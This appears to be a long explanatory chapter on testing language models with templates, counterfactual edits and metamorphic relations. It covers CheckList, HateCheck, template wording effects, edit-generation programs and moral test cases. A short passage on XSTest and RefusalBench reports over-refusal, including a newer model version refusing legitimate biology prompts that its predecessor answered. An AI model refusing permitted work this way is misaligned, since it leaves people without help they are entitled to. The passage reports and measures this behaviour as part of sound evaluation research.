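Twelve sentences from one template provide much less information than twelve separate tests. Suppose a model understands "didn't" but misreads every sentence with "can't say I". It fails 6 of the 12 sentences, or 50%. If the tester adds three more negations that the model understands, the template produces 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 sentences, and the failure rate drops to 20% although the model is the same. Because the rate depends on the word lists, it is a poor estimate of how often the model would fail on real reviews. But either version of the test reveals that the model misreads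 "can't say I".

### What CheckList found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them on sentences from film reviews. Google's program failed on 76.4% of the sentences built from the template above. The table shows each system's failure rate on some of the other tests.

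| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "That is a private aircraft." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral: "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negated negative: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Late negation: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
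| Change of location (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Added insult (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These systems are now outdated, but the table is still useful for learning how to read such results. BERT rarely gave the neutral answer that both tests required, because its training data had only positive and negative labels. It failed 98.4% of the negated neutral sentences, but it also failed 94.6% of the neutral sentences without a negation, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of a severe problem with negation. The commercial programs handled plain neutral sentences well and negated ones much worse, so their problem probably was negation.

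Ordinary test scores had hidden such faults. On the film review sentences that contained a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. Real reviews presumably contain enough other clues that a model can often classify them correctly without understanding the negation. The main argument for narrow, artificial tests is that they have few such clues, so when a model fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", little besides the negation could have caused the mistake.

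Templates can also separate two possible causes of a model's errors. Another BERT model, trained to answer questions about a passage, received statements such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to name the doctor. It wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases where the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2% of cases where the man was. For secretaries the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. The grammar was the same throughout, so trouble with negation alone can't explain the difference. The model must also have relied on gender stereotypes about the two jobs.

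### Whether the grid helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues also had the team behind Microsoft's sentiment program use CheckList for about five hours. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about, even though they had already tested the program extensively, including on negation. There was no comparison group, so five hours of concentrated testing by another method might also have found new bugs.

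The second study compared three groups of six people, who each spent two hours, including instructions, testing a BERT model that judged whether two questions were duplicates. One group worked without guidance, one received a short list of capabilities, and one received both the list and the template tools. Participants rated the bugs they found, and the last row of the table counts those they considered at least worth investigating and fixing.

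| Average per person | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given a list of what to test and templates wrote more than twice as many tests as those without guidance and found almost three times as many bugs. The list seems to account for most of the additional bugs. The templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs per person, which is within the variation between participants. Someone who writes moral variants by hand may therefore get much of the benefit by listing what to test before starting.

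### HateCheck

The right answer to a CheckList test is usually obvious, but in hate speech detection it depends on the definition of hate speech, which people disagree about. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for this task, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to that group.

Röttger and colleagues collected 59 candidate functions, meaning kinds of text that a detector should classify correctly, from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organizations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that people who quote abuse to condemn it get flagged themselves. The researchers kept 29 functions, dropping those that required more context than a single English text provides and those on which there was no broad agreement about what is hateful. They dropped humor for the second reason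 because, as one interviewee put it, "it's a value judgment thing".

Eighteen of the functions cover hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and abuse with altered spelling. The other eleven cover harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. The researchers made each harmless text by minimally editing a hateful case, for example by changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Most cases came from 460 templates, many with a slot for one of seven protected groups.

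Ten trained annotators checked the labels, five for each of the 3,901 cases. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 cases where fewer than four annotators agreed with the label, along with every other case from the same templates, so that no group would end up with fewer cases than the others. That left 3,728 cases.

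Agreement was this high partly because the researchers had already dropped the functions that people disagreed about and had trained the annotators. The result shows that people can apply a definition consistently to clear cases, but not that they agree about hate speech in general. A moral test suite built the same way would have reliable labels but leave out many of the dilemmas that make moral judgment difficult.

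The harmless cases were essential for showing how often models mistake harmless text for hate. Perspective, a moderation model from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It was right on 3.8% of sentences that negate something hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, another commercial product, scored 96.2% on those sentences, but only because it labeled nearly everything harmless, and it caught 9.0% of the hateful cases.

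One BERT model's accuracy also varied with the group named in otherwise identical template sentences. It was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and 69% to 74% of those about each of the other groups.

### What the author did not think of

A test suite can only cover cases that its writers think of. Microsoft's team tested hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and implied complaints such as "I wish it was good", which Ribeiro and colleagues had not considered. One person interviewed for HateCheck described abuse she received as a black woman that was both racist and sexist, but HateCheck has no cases for such combinations.

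Srinivasan and Abdel (2025), in *GenFair*, tried to fill this kind of gap with a program that varies several traits of a person at once. They report a fault detection rate of 0.73 on GPT-4, compared with 0.54 for ordinary templates. However, they counted any unexpected change in the tone of an answer as a fault. In one of their examples, an edit turns a female beginner engineer who wants career advice into a male senior engineer. Advice to a beginner may reasonably have a different tone, so some of the additional faults may be false violations.

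Template sentences can also be unnatural, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Filling slots mechanically can even break the grammar. A reworded template in *Mind the Language Gap* (2025) produced "Is a men better than a women?" Inserting a negation automatically can also change the meaning in unintended ways. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used a language model to check such insertions, and the check flagged 16.9% as not simply negating the original question. Most of these used "never", which adds a claim about time, although the check was particularly strict about that word.

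Even a well-written short test may not predict what a model does in longer texts. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) ranked seven language models by gender bias on short tests, such as whether a male or female word is more likely to follow "accountant is". They then measured the same kind of bias in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. The least biased model on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the longer tasks. Results on the three longer tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so the artificiality of the short tests may not fully explain the mismatch. A model may not have one overall level of gender bias that every test could measure.

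### When a rewording changes the result

A more basic problem is that rewording a template can change a test's result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies by hand and had experts review the changes. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTION] due to the situation". They then checked whether RoBERTa still gave significantly different sentiment scores to sentences about men and women.

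Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. In nine of these a significant difference disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the direction reversed. The twelve cases where a difference appeared or disappeared are weaker evidence than they seem, because a small change can push a result across the threshold for significance.

A test of the traits RoBERTa associates with men and women shows more clearly how template wording affects measured bias. It measures the share of negative traits that the model linked more strongly to men than to women, so 50% would mean balance. The share was 21% with the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", 71% when "is" was changed to "was", and 3% with "can be described as". A researcher could have concluded that the model linked negative traits mainly to men or almost entirely to women, depending on the wording. Seshadri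 and colleagues summarize the overall change as a 162% increase, from 21% to an average of 55%, which sounds like a rise in bias even though 55% is closer to balance. They also report a 127% increase in one measure of bias for toxicity detection and an 81% reduction in one for natural language inference.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made similar changes to two bias tests and found that the models' ranking changed too. One test measures how often a model links "he" and "she" to different people in otherwise identical sentences. One model seemed biased on a sentence with the verb "warned", but not when "cautioned" replaced it. The model may have learned an association between "he" and "warned" that has nothing to do with occupations.

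The other test uses pairs such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", where the correct answer is always neutral. Negating both verbs leaves that answer correct, but for one model it changed the score from 41.64 to 13.40. Selvam and colleagues call this a large reduction in bias, but they also define the score so that higher values mean less bias, so it is unclear whether bias rose or fell. The test counts every departure from "neutral" as bias, including errors a model makes because it associates "not" with contradiction.

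This test has about two million sentence pairs, all from one template. Adding more words to its lists would make the score look more precise without showing how much it depends on the template's wording. A tester who wants to measure bias, not just find examples of it, needs many differently worded templates and should report how much the results vary between them.

Newer models are sensitive to wording too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that few models kept stable scores when researchers paraphrased benchmark questions, and most of the others did worse. Recent benchmarks were less affected, perhaps because fewer of their questions had appeared in training data. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), paraphrasing a well-known bias test raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

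### Test suites for newer models

Some of the faults that HateCheck found in 2020 have persisted. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and tested twelve models, including OpenAI's o3, which had the best overall scores in all four languages. The models generally recognized threats and slurs but did poorly on negated hate, and worst on texts that quote or mention abuse to condemn it. The researchers also had a language model write more test cases, but native speakers found that only 47% to 70% of these, depending on the language, tested the intended function.

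Negation matters for moral cases because it can turn an instruction into a prohibition. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Elkins and Chun found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

A model may fail a test because the test is wrong. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) applied tests based on CheckList to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 50 source cases for each of two tasks. On yes-or-no questions without background information, the models did worst on negation, with pass rates of 60% to 68%. But one of the edits changes "common" to "not uncommon", and the test counts the opposite answer as correct. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that understood the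 question would fail.

Their evidence for gender bias has a similar problem. The sentiment label for "The traffic is heavy" changed from negative to neutral when the sentence became "She thinks the traffic is heavy". The edit added both "she" and "thinks", and without a matching sentence about a man, nobody can tell which word caused the change.

Stability can also be mistaken for quality. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on reworded versions of 19 science and mathematics problems and measured how much the rewording changed each solution's similarity to a reference solution. Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, was the most stable, with little change in 79.6% of cases. But among the four Qwen3 and Hermes models, the more stable a model was, the less similar its solutions were on average to the reference solutions. A model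 whose solutions are already far from the reference may have less room to get worse.

*XSTest* (2023) uses HateCheck's design to test whether chat models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. A model that complied with every request would get a perfect score on these, so XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts, made by minimal edits to safe ones, such as replacing the Python process with a person.

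Running the same prompts on successive versions of a model can show when its behavior changed. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports testing three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 prompts about biological research, with five runs per prompt. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had usually answered, with no changes in the other direction. The refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for legitimate ones fell from 0.667 to 0.234, so the new version was stricter but worse at telling the two apart. The overall refusal rate alone would not have shown this, because it rises whether or not the added refusals are justified.

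## Programs and language models that generate counterfactual edits

Templates produce many sentences quickly, but the sentences are short and alike. To edit texts that people wrote, a tester needs either human editors or a program that can rewrite text it has not seen before. Such programs differ mainly in whether the user chooses the kind of edit and its place in the sentence, the label the edited text should have, or the answer a particular model should give for it.

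### Choosing the kind of edit

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, including some of the human edits by Kaushik and colleagues and by Gardner and colleagues. The model learned to write the second sentence of a pair when given the first. Each pair had one of eight codes for the main change. For "A dog is embraced by the woman", the negation code adds "not", the quantifier code produces "Three dogs are embraced", the lexical code replaces one word, such as "embraced" with "attacked", and the shuffle code swaps the dog and the woman. The other four codes insert, delete or replace short phrases, or change the grammar.

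The user can also put blanks where the change should go. With the negation code, "It is ___ great for ___" becomes "It is not great for children". If the user supplies only the sentence, the program picks the code and the blanks itself. Comparable models without such codes filled the blank in "It is ___ great for kids" with words such as "also" instead of "not".

Polyjuice does not determine the labels of the variants it generates. Changing "great for kids" to "great for no one" reverses the sentiment, but the same kind of edit might leave the label unchanged in another task. Wu and colleagues therefore paid workers to label the variants. Labeling took a median of 10 seconds per variant, or about 36 seconds per usable SNLI variant after they excluded careless workers and unnatural sentences. They put the time to write an SNLI edit by hand at about two minutes, so labeling a generated variant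 took about 70% less time.

Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the variants had the same label as the source sentence. The others served as contrast sets and were about as hard for models as sets written by experts. On short film reviews, a RoBERTa model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.9% on the variants, and it classified both versions correctly in 76.1% of pairs. BERT's scores on the experts' edits of IMDb reviews were similar.

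A program can also try edits that a tester might not think of, such as negating a sentence with "no" instead of "not". Wu and colleagues took 895 natural language inference pairs that a RoBERTa model had correctly called neutral, and used Polyjuice to negate the hypotheses. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the model's answer to contradiction in about 43% of cases. Replacing a word such as "a" or "the" with "no" did so in 92.8%. Some of the new answers were correct, but many were not. For example, the premise that a woman is holding a baby by a window doesn't contradict the hypothesis "No woman is looking out the window".

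In a pilot study on natural language inference and duplicate questions, random edits seemed no more useful for training than the same number of ordinary examples. Training on the edits helped only after Wu and colleagues directed them at particular patterns, such as prepositions. They suspect that Polyjuice lacks the information about each task needed to identify which changes matter.

### Choosing who does what to whom

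*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the user finer control. A program first labels the roles in a sentence. In "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient (here, the person acted on), and the opening phrase is the location. The user changes this description, and a language model writes a sentence to match. Swapping the agent and the patient gives "the athlete comforted the doctor". Changing the location to a time while keeping the word "in" can give "In the midst of the earthquake". Users can combine such changes.

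Language models tend to produce likely sentences, which makes it hard to get them to follow unusual instructions. A doctor in an operating room is more likely to comfort than to be comforted, so a model may write that the doctor comforts someone even when the description specifies the reverse. To counter this, Ross and colleagues added 541,000 mismatched pairs of descriptions and sentences to 223,000 correct pairs, and trained the model to avoid the mismatches. On random instructions, some of them impossible to follow, the model still gave phrases the requested role only 70.5% of the time.

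They then tried to reproduce existing contrast sets with Tailor. For each of four tasks, two of the researchers looked at 100 source texts and counted how often Tailor had produced an edit that changed the correct answer and needed at most minor fixes. With one attempt per text, Tailor succeeded for 71% to 82% of the texts in three of the tasks. In the fourth, the grammar task that includes "They demanded talks with great urgency", it succeeded for 65% with ten attempts per text. People still have to read every edit, but that takes much less time than writing one.

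Adding about 11,000 of Tailor's sentences with swapped roles to the SNLI training data, an increase of 2%, raised a RoBERTa model's score from 64.7% to 70.5% on a test for over-reliance on shared words. Accuracy rose from 30.5% to 59.7% on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, but fell from 99.0% to 81.3% on pairs where it does. So part of what the model learned was to answer "does not follow" more often.

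### Choosing the label

*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) starts with the intended label, whereas users of Polyjuice find out the label only after the program has written the variant. A classifier trained on the task identifies the words that most influence its answer. A language model then replaces those words with others that suit the new label, for example changing "The men riding together" to "The men riding horses". AutoCAD keeps the result only if the same classifier gives it the intended label.

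AutoCAD's weakness is that its classifier was trained on data with artifacts. If the classifier treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it may accept an edit just because the edit adds "not". Wen and colleagues tried to limit the problem by editing only examples that the classifier had labeled correctly. But a classifier can label an example correctly by relying on an artifact, as hypothesis-only classifiers often did. The words that AutoCAD's classifier chose matched those that people had marked as important only moderately well, scoring 0.46 where 1 is a perfect match.

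Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, used one model to write the edits and another to judge them. Their procedure edits the premise of an SNLI pair in four steps:

1. A program divides the premise into phrases.
2. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, receives the premise with one phrase blanked out, along with the hypothesis and the intended label, and fills the blank. It does this for every phrase, because nobody knows in advance which one will change the label.
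3. Simple rules discard edits that copy the instructions, rely on common negation words or share too many words with the hypothesis.
4. DeBERTa, a smaller model trained for natural language inference, judges the remaining edits.

If *P* is the original premise, *P′* the edited one, *H* the hypothesis and *l′* the intended label, the judge's score is

Δ = *p*(*l′* | *P′*, *H*) − *p*(*l′* | *P*, *H*)

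For example, if the judge gave "entailment" a probability of 5% before the edit and 90% after it, the score is 0.85. The procedure keeps edits with a large positive score.

Chen and colleagues had three paid workers label each pair in a sample of 510 edited pairs, without seeing the originals. The majority chose the intended label for 83.1% of DISCO's edits and for 82.6% of the human edits by Kaushik and colleagues, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The human edits had already passed a check by three other workers, so some of the remaining 17% is probably due to disagreement between people rather than bad editing.

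DISCO was least successful at generating contradictions. Of its edits meant to turn an entailment into a contradiction, 78.5% succeeded, compared with 86.4% of the human ones, and nearly all its failures were neutral instead. Chen and colleagues think that people produce contradictions reliably by using simple tricks such as negation. Those tricks also create artifacts, so DISCO's success rate may be lower partly because it avoids them.

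Adding about 65,000 of DISCO's examples to 100,000 SNLI pairs raised a RoBERTa model's average score from 71.0% to 77.5% on tests for known shortcuts, and from 76.7% to 79.4% on other kinds of text. Adding the human-edited data gave lower scores than adding DISCO's on nine of the ten tests, but it contained only about 8,300 examples, so the comparison favors DISCO. Quantity alone is not enough, since adding about 92,000 of Tailor's examples lowered the score on all ten tests, although a much smaller amount had helped in the experiment by Ross and colleagues.

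### Small edits or natural ones

A small edit makes it easier to tell what caused a change in the model's answer, but small edits often sound odd or fail to change the label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* gives the example of a positive comment from a player who had to rent a console to play a game and "can't wait to buy it" for another console. To make the comment negative, one program changed "Unfortunately" at the start to "Fortunately", which left it positive. A method that allows larger edits rewrote the end so that the player "can't recommend it".

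The looser method extracts the main concepts from the source text, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 trained only on positive or only on negative reviews then writes a new text that must mention them. The table compares the results with human edits and with the output of two programs that make minimal edits. Edit distance measures how much of the source text changed. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a separate language model, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

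| Source of the edits | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Program that removes or replaces words | 8 | 29.1 |
| Program that substitutes opposites | 13 | 65.6 |
| Paid workers | 20 | 19.3 |
| Looser method, keeping the longest neutral opening | 48 | 12.7 |
| Looser method, keeping only the first word | 89 | 14.1 |
| Same, without the required concepts | 97 | 4.6 |

The most fluent texts, in the last row, are hardly edits, and models trained on them did worse on nearly every test. Among edits that kept the concepts, models trained on those closer to the originals scored 89.3% on the experts' contrast sets, compared with 88.4% for models trained on looser ones. The best training data therefore seems to lie between minimal edits and free rewriting.

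The looser method has a more serious problem for testing. The researchers read 50 edits from the version that keeps the neutral opening, and only about half had changed the sentiment. Training on such edits still helped, but about half the items in a test made from them would be mislabeled, and the researchers advise against using them as tests without human labels.

Longer texts often need several edits at once. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tested whether a toxicity detector reacts to mentions of particular groups. They gave a large language model online comments with plain instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". In a comment about headscarves, the model replaced "headscarves" with "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man". Swapping only the religion would have left a comment that made little sense,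 but the model's version also changed the gender, which could affect the detector's score.

Fryer and colleagues had people rate whether each rewrite was fluent, whether it still referred to the group, whether its label was unchanged, and how similar its meaning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Only the last rating could have caught the change of gender, and a rewrite needed just 2 points to pass. Rewrites of moral cases can also change more than intended. If a tester turns Ana's friend into her employer, helping with the move may start to look like paid work, and a natural rewrite would probably change the nature of the help too.

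### Changing the label or changing the model's answer

Researchers call an edit "valid" in two senses. In work on training data and contrast sets, a valid edit changes the true label, as judged by people. In work on explaining models, it changes the answer of the model under study, whether or not the new answer is right. Moving the girl and her ox to the Sahara is valid in the first sense, but not in the second if the model's answer does not depend on the premise. Removing "(AFP)" from a news article was valid only in the second sense, because it changed a classifier's answer but not the article's topic.

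Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, studied validity in the second sense. They asked language models to edit descriptions so that the models' own answers would change. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The task has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so the researchers could get the model's prediction for all 1,920 combinations and see exactly where its answer changes. The model then edited each description, and the researchers gave it the edited version in a fresh conversation.

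On this income data, an average of 97.14% of the edits by seven models changed the model's answer. When the instructions asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the average fell to 36.30%.

To see how large the edits were, Mayne and colleagues measured how far each successful one went beyond what was necessary:

excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z′*) − *d*(*z*, *z\**)

Here *z* is the original description, *z′* is the model's edit and *z\** is the closest description that would have changed the answer. The distance *d* ranges from 0 to 1. In a task about house prices, o3's edits always changed the answer when there was no limit on their size, but their average excess was 0.42. In 46% of cases where o3 had to make a house expensive, it set every feature to its maximum: four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When o3 was asked for a minimal edit, the average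 excess fell to 0.01, but only about 40% of the edits changed the answer.

The stronger models probably failed because they could not predict their own answers. In 30 records of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to predict them, and instructions to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The models' failures were not due to an inability to compare distances, since o3 was right every time when asked which of four houses was closest to a given one. Unstable answers also explain little. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3, 91.4% of the failed edits failed under every wording.

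None of this measures how well language models change true labels. A model can correctly distinguish the Sahara from a green field without being able to predict its own behavior. The result is still a reason for caution when asking for "minimal" edits, because an edit that is too small can also leave the true label unchanged.

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) introduces iFlip, a program in which a language model edits a text to change the answer of a separate classifier, here BERT. The program stops if BERT gives the intended answer; otherwise, the language model gets feedback and revises its edit. The feedback may be BERT's confidence in its answer, a list of the words that influenced BERT most, or the language model's own written critique.

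The table compares results for Llama 3.3 with written critiques to results for a single request for a minimal edit. The flip rate is the share of variants for which BERT's prediction differs from its prediction for the source text. Similarity measures how close the two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

| Text edited | Flip rate, single request | Flip rate, iFlip | Similarity, single request | Similarity, iFlip |
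|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| News articles | 41.6% | 90.0% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SNLI premises | 40.2% | 56.6% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SNLI hypotheses | 53.4% | 68.0% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The higher flip rate came with larger changes in meaning, except on film reviews. The content of the feedback may also matter less than the repeated attempts. When a smaller model, OLMo 2, edited SNLI premises, the flip rate was 30.5% with a single request and 50.8% with repeated attempts without feedback. Written critiques raised it to 63.8%, and feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words raised it to 67.2%. Stopping at the first success was important because further revisions sometimes undid it.

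A program that keeps editing a text until BERT changes its answer will also collect edits that change BERT's answer but not the true label. The training results suggest that this happened with SNLI premises. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with the edits iFlip made using OLMo 2, then tested them on human-edited texts. For film reviews, accuracy rose from 50.1% without edits to as much as 90.9%, almost the same as with human edits (91.3%). For SNLI premises, accuracy was 33.4% without edits, 50.9% with human edits and at most 33.0% with iFlip's. Human edits had an advantage because they resembled the test texts, but iFlip's edits should still have helped a little if most of them had changed the true label correctly.

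A test of moral judgment measures whether a model changes its verdict, so testers can't also use that change to choose the variants. If they keep only the variants that change a model's verdict, that model's flip rate will be 100%, however good its judgment is.

### Machine edits and human edits

The comparison between DISCO and paid workers shows that machine edits can match human ones on validity, at least in natural language inference and after strict filtering. Filtering also explains much of their fluency. Workers thought that native speakers had likely written 76% to 86% of Polyjuice's unselected sentences, depending on the task. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues looked for edits that would make a model react in surprising ways. Two graduate students spent up to two hours writing such edits for 20 questions. A rater found 85% of their sentences natural, compared with 95% of the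 Polyjuice edits that a program had selected for the same purpose. The students had sometimes resorted to strange sentences to surprise the model, whereas the program could easily discard bad candidates.

Automatic edits were more varied than human ones in one comparison and less varied in another. DISCO's edits were more varied than those of human editors, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on a measure of how much the edited texts resemble each other. Tailor's were less varied than experts' on one kind of grammar edit, where 78% of the new words it introduced were distinct, compared with 99% for the experts. But fewer than 15% of Tailor's distinct words overlapped with those the experts had chosen, so using both would produce a wider range of words than using either alone.

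People also have blind spots when they choose the edits themselves. Wu and colleagues showed 13 graduate students a model's answer and scores estimating how much each word had influenced it, then let them explore with their own edits. In 84% of their edits, the students changed the words with the highest scores. They then predicted the model's answers to Polyjuice's surprising edits and were wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

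### When one model writes, labels and answers

Using one language model to write the variants, label them and answer them is convenient, but the same mistakes will tend to recur at each step. Suppose a model treats tiredness as a full excuse for breaking a promise, which most people would not. When prompted for a variant in which Ana did nothing wrong, it writes that she was tired. It labels this variant "not wrong" and later gives the same answer, so the test marks the answer correct. If the model also does not account for the possibility that the friend released Ana from her promise, it will never write that variant, and the test can't reveal the omission.

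A separate judge helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the model under test. Suppose there are two possible labels, the model is wrong on 20% of the variants and the judge on 10%. If the judge's mistakes all fall on variants that the model also gets wrong, the two agree on 90% of the variants, and the model's accuracy appears to be 90% instead of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on

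0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The model now looks worse than it is, but a person who reads the disagreements can find nine tenths of its errors, compared with only half in the first case.

A model can also have an advantage on a test because it has seen the same writer's edits. Chen and colleagues measured how often RoBERTa got both versions of a pair right. On a human-written test, it scored 64.1% after training on DISCO's edits and 63.6% after training on human ones. On two tests with GPT-3's edits, the scores were 60.3% against 54.1% and 47.7% against 42.8%. People labeled all three tests, so shared labeling errors can't explain why DISCO's advantage was much larger on GPT-3's edits. RoBERTa had probably learned some of the patterns in GPT-3's edits. A language model may benefit similarly on a test it wrote, even if people supply the labels.

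If the same model must write the edits and answer the edited cases, it should at least answer in a separate conversation, as in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, because seeing its earlier answer could influence the new one. A separate conversation doesn't remove errors the model makes every time.

Automatic judges also affect which variants are kept. DISCO keeps an edit only if its judge model assigns the intended label a much higher probability after the edit, and Chen and colleagues suspect that many of the rejected edits had in fact changed the label. Such a filter would probably discard many moral variants on which reasonable people disagree, much as HateCheck's builders left out disputed kinds of text.

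## Stating metamorphic relations for moral cases

A language model can write hundreds of variants of Ana's promise in a few minutes, but they are of no use as a test until someone decides how the verdicts on them should compare. A metamorphic relation specifies this for a whole class of edits. To turn a moral claim into a relation, a tester has to state which edit the claim covers, how the edit should affect the verdict, and what else has to be true of the case. Stating these last conditions takes the most work because people usually leave them unsaid.

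### Two relations for Ana's promise

Suppose a model rates how much blame Ana deserves on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *B*(*x*) be its average rating for a text *x* over several runs, and let *ε* be a small tolerance for the remaining variation, based on the noise floor. Let *s* be the source case, *d* the version with Sunday instead of Saturday, and *c* the version in which the child falls ill.

The claim that the day makes no moral difference becomes an invariance relation:

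|*B*(*d*) − *B*(*s*)| ≤ *ε*

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, list the day of the week among the details that people disregard when they come across an injured person in the street. In Ana's case, though, the day is part of what she promised, so the relation needs some conditions:

- The edit changes the day everywhere. If a longer text says that Ana stays home on Saturday, and the edit moves only the promise to Sunday, she hasn't broken it.
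- Neither day has a special meaning for Ana or her friend, such as a religious ban on work.
- Nothing else in the case depends on the day, such as a lease that ends on Saturday night.

The claim that a sick child is an excuse becomes a directional relation:

*B*(*c*) ≤ *B*(*s*) + *ε*

This assumes that the child needs care, that nobody else can provide it, that Ana stays home for that reason, and that the child was well when she made the promise. The text says only that the child falls ill and Ana stays home. Most people will infer the rest, but a model may not, so a careful tester would state some of it in both versions, for instance by calling Ana a single parent.

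The relation requires only that blame does not rise. A stricter relation, requiring blame to fall, would catch a model that ignores the illness, but it would also penalize a model that rates broken promises severely or one that assigned Ana no blame in the original case. A tester can reasonably use both, treating a rise in blame as a probable error and an unchanged rating as a reason to read the model's answer.

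### Where the expected verdict comes from

If a model consistently blames Ana more when her child is ill, what this shows depends on why the tester expected otherwise.

The expectation may come from a moral theory. Utilitarianism judges acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, and staying home does more good when a child needs care. The violation then shows that the model's verdict conflicts with utilitarianism, which is a mistake only if utilitarianism is right about such cases or the model had instructions to apply it. The conflict could also count against the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) explains that people may reject a moral theory because, on reflection, they cannot accept what it implies about particular cases. Relations on which rival theories agree, such as the one about the day, avoid this problem but reveal the least about hard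 moral questions.

A tester can instead survey people about both versions. A violation then shows that the model's judgments differ from those of the people surveyed. Comparing a model with a reference like this is common. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 studies of moral competence in language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference such as the answers of paid workers or experts, and only 28 checked whether judgments were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

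Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that there is no neutral way to combine their answers. The majority's answers can even contradict each other. Suppose three people agree that Ana did wrong if and only if her promise was binding and she had no good excuse.

| | Was the promise binding? | Did she lack a good excuse? | Did she do wrong? |
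|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority holds that Ana broke a binding promise without a good excuse and did nothing wrong.

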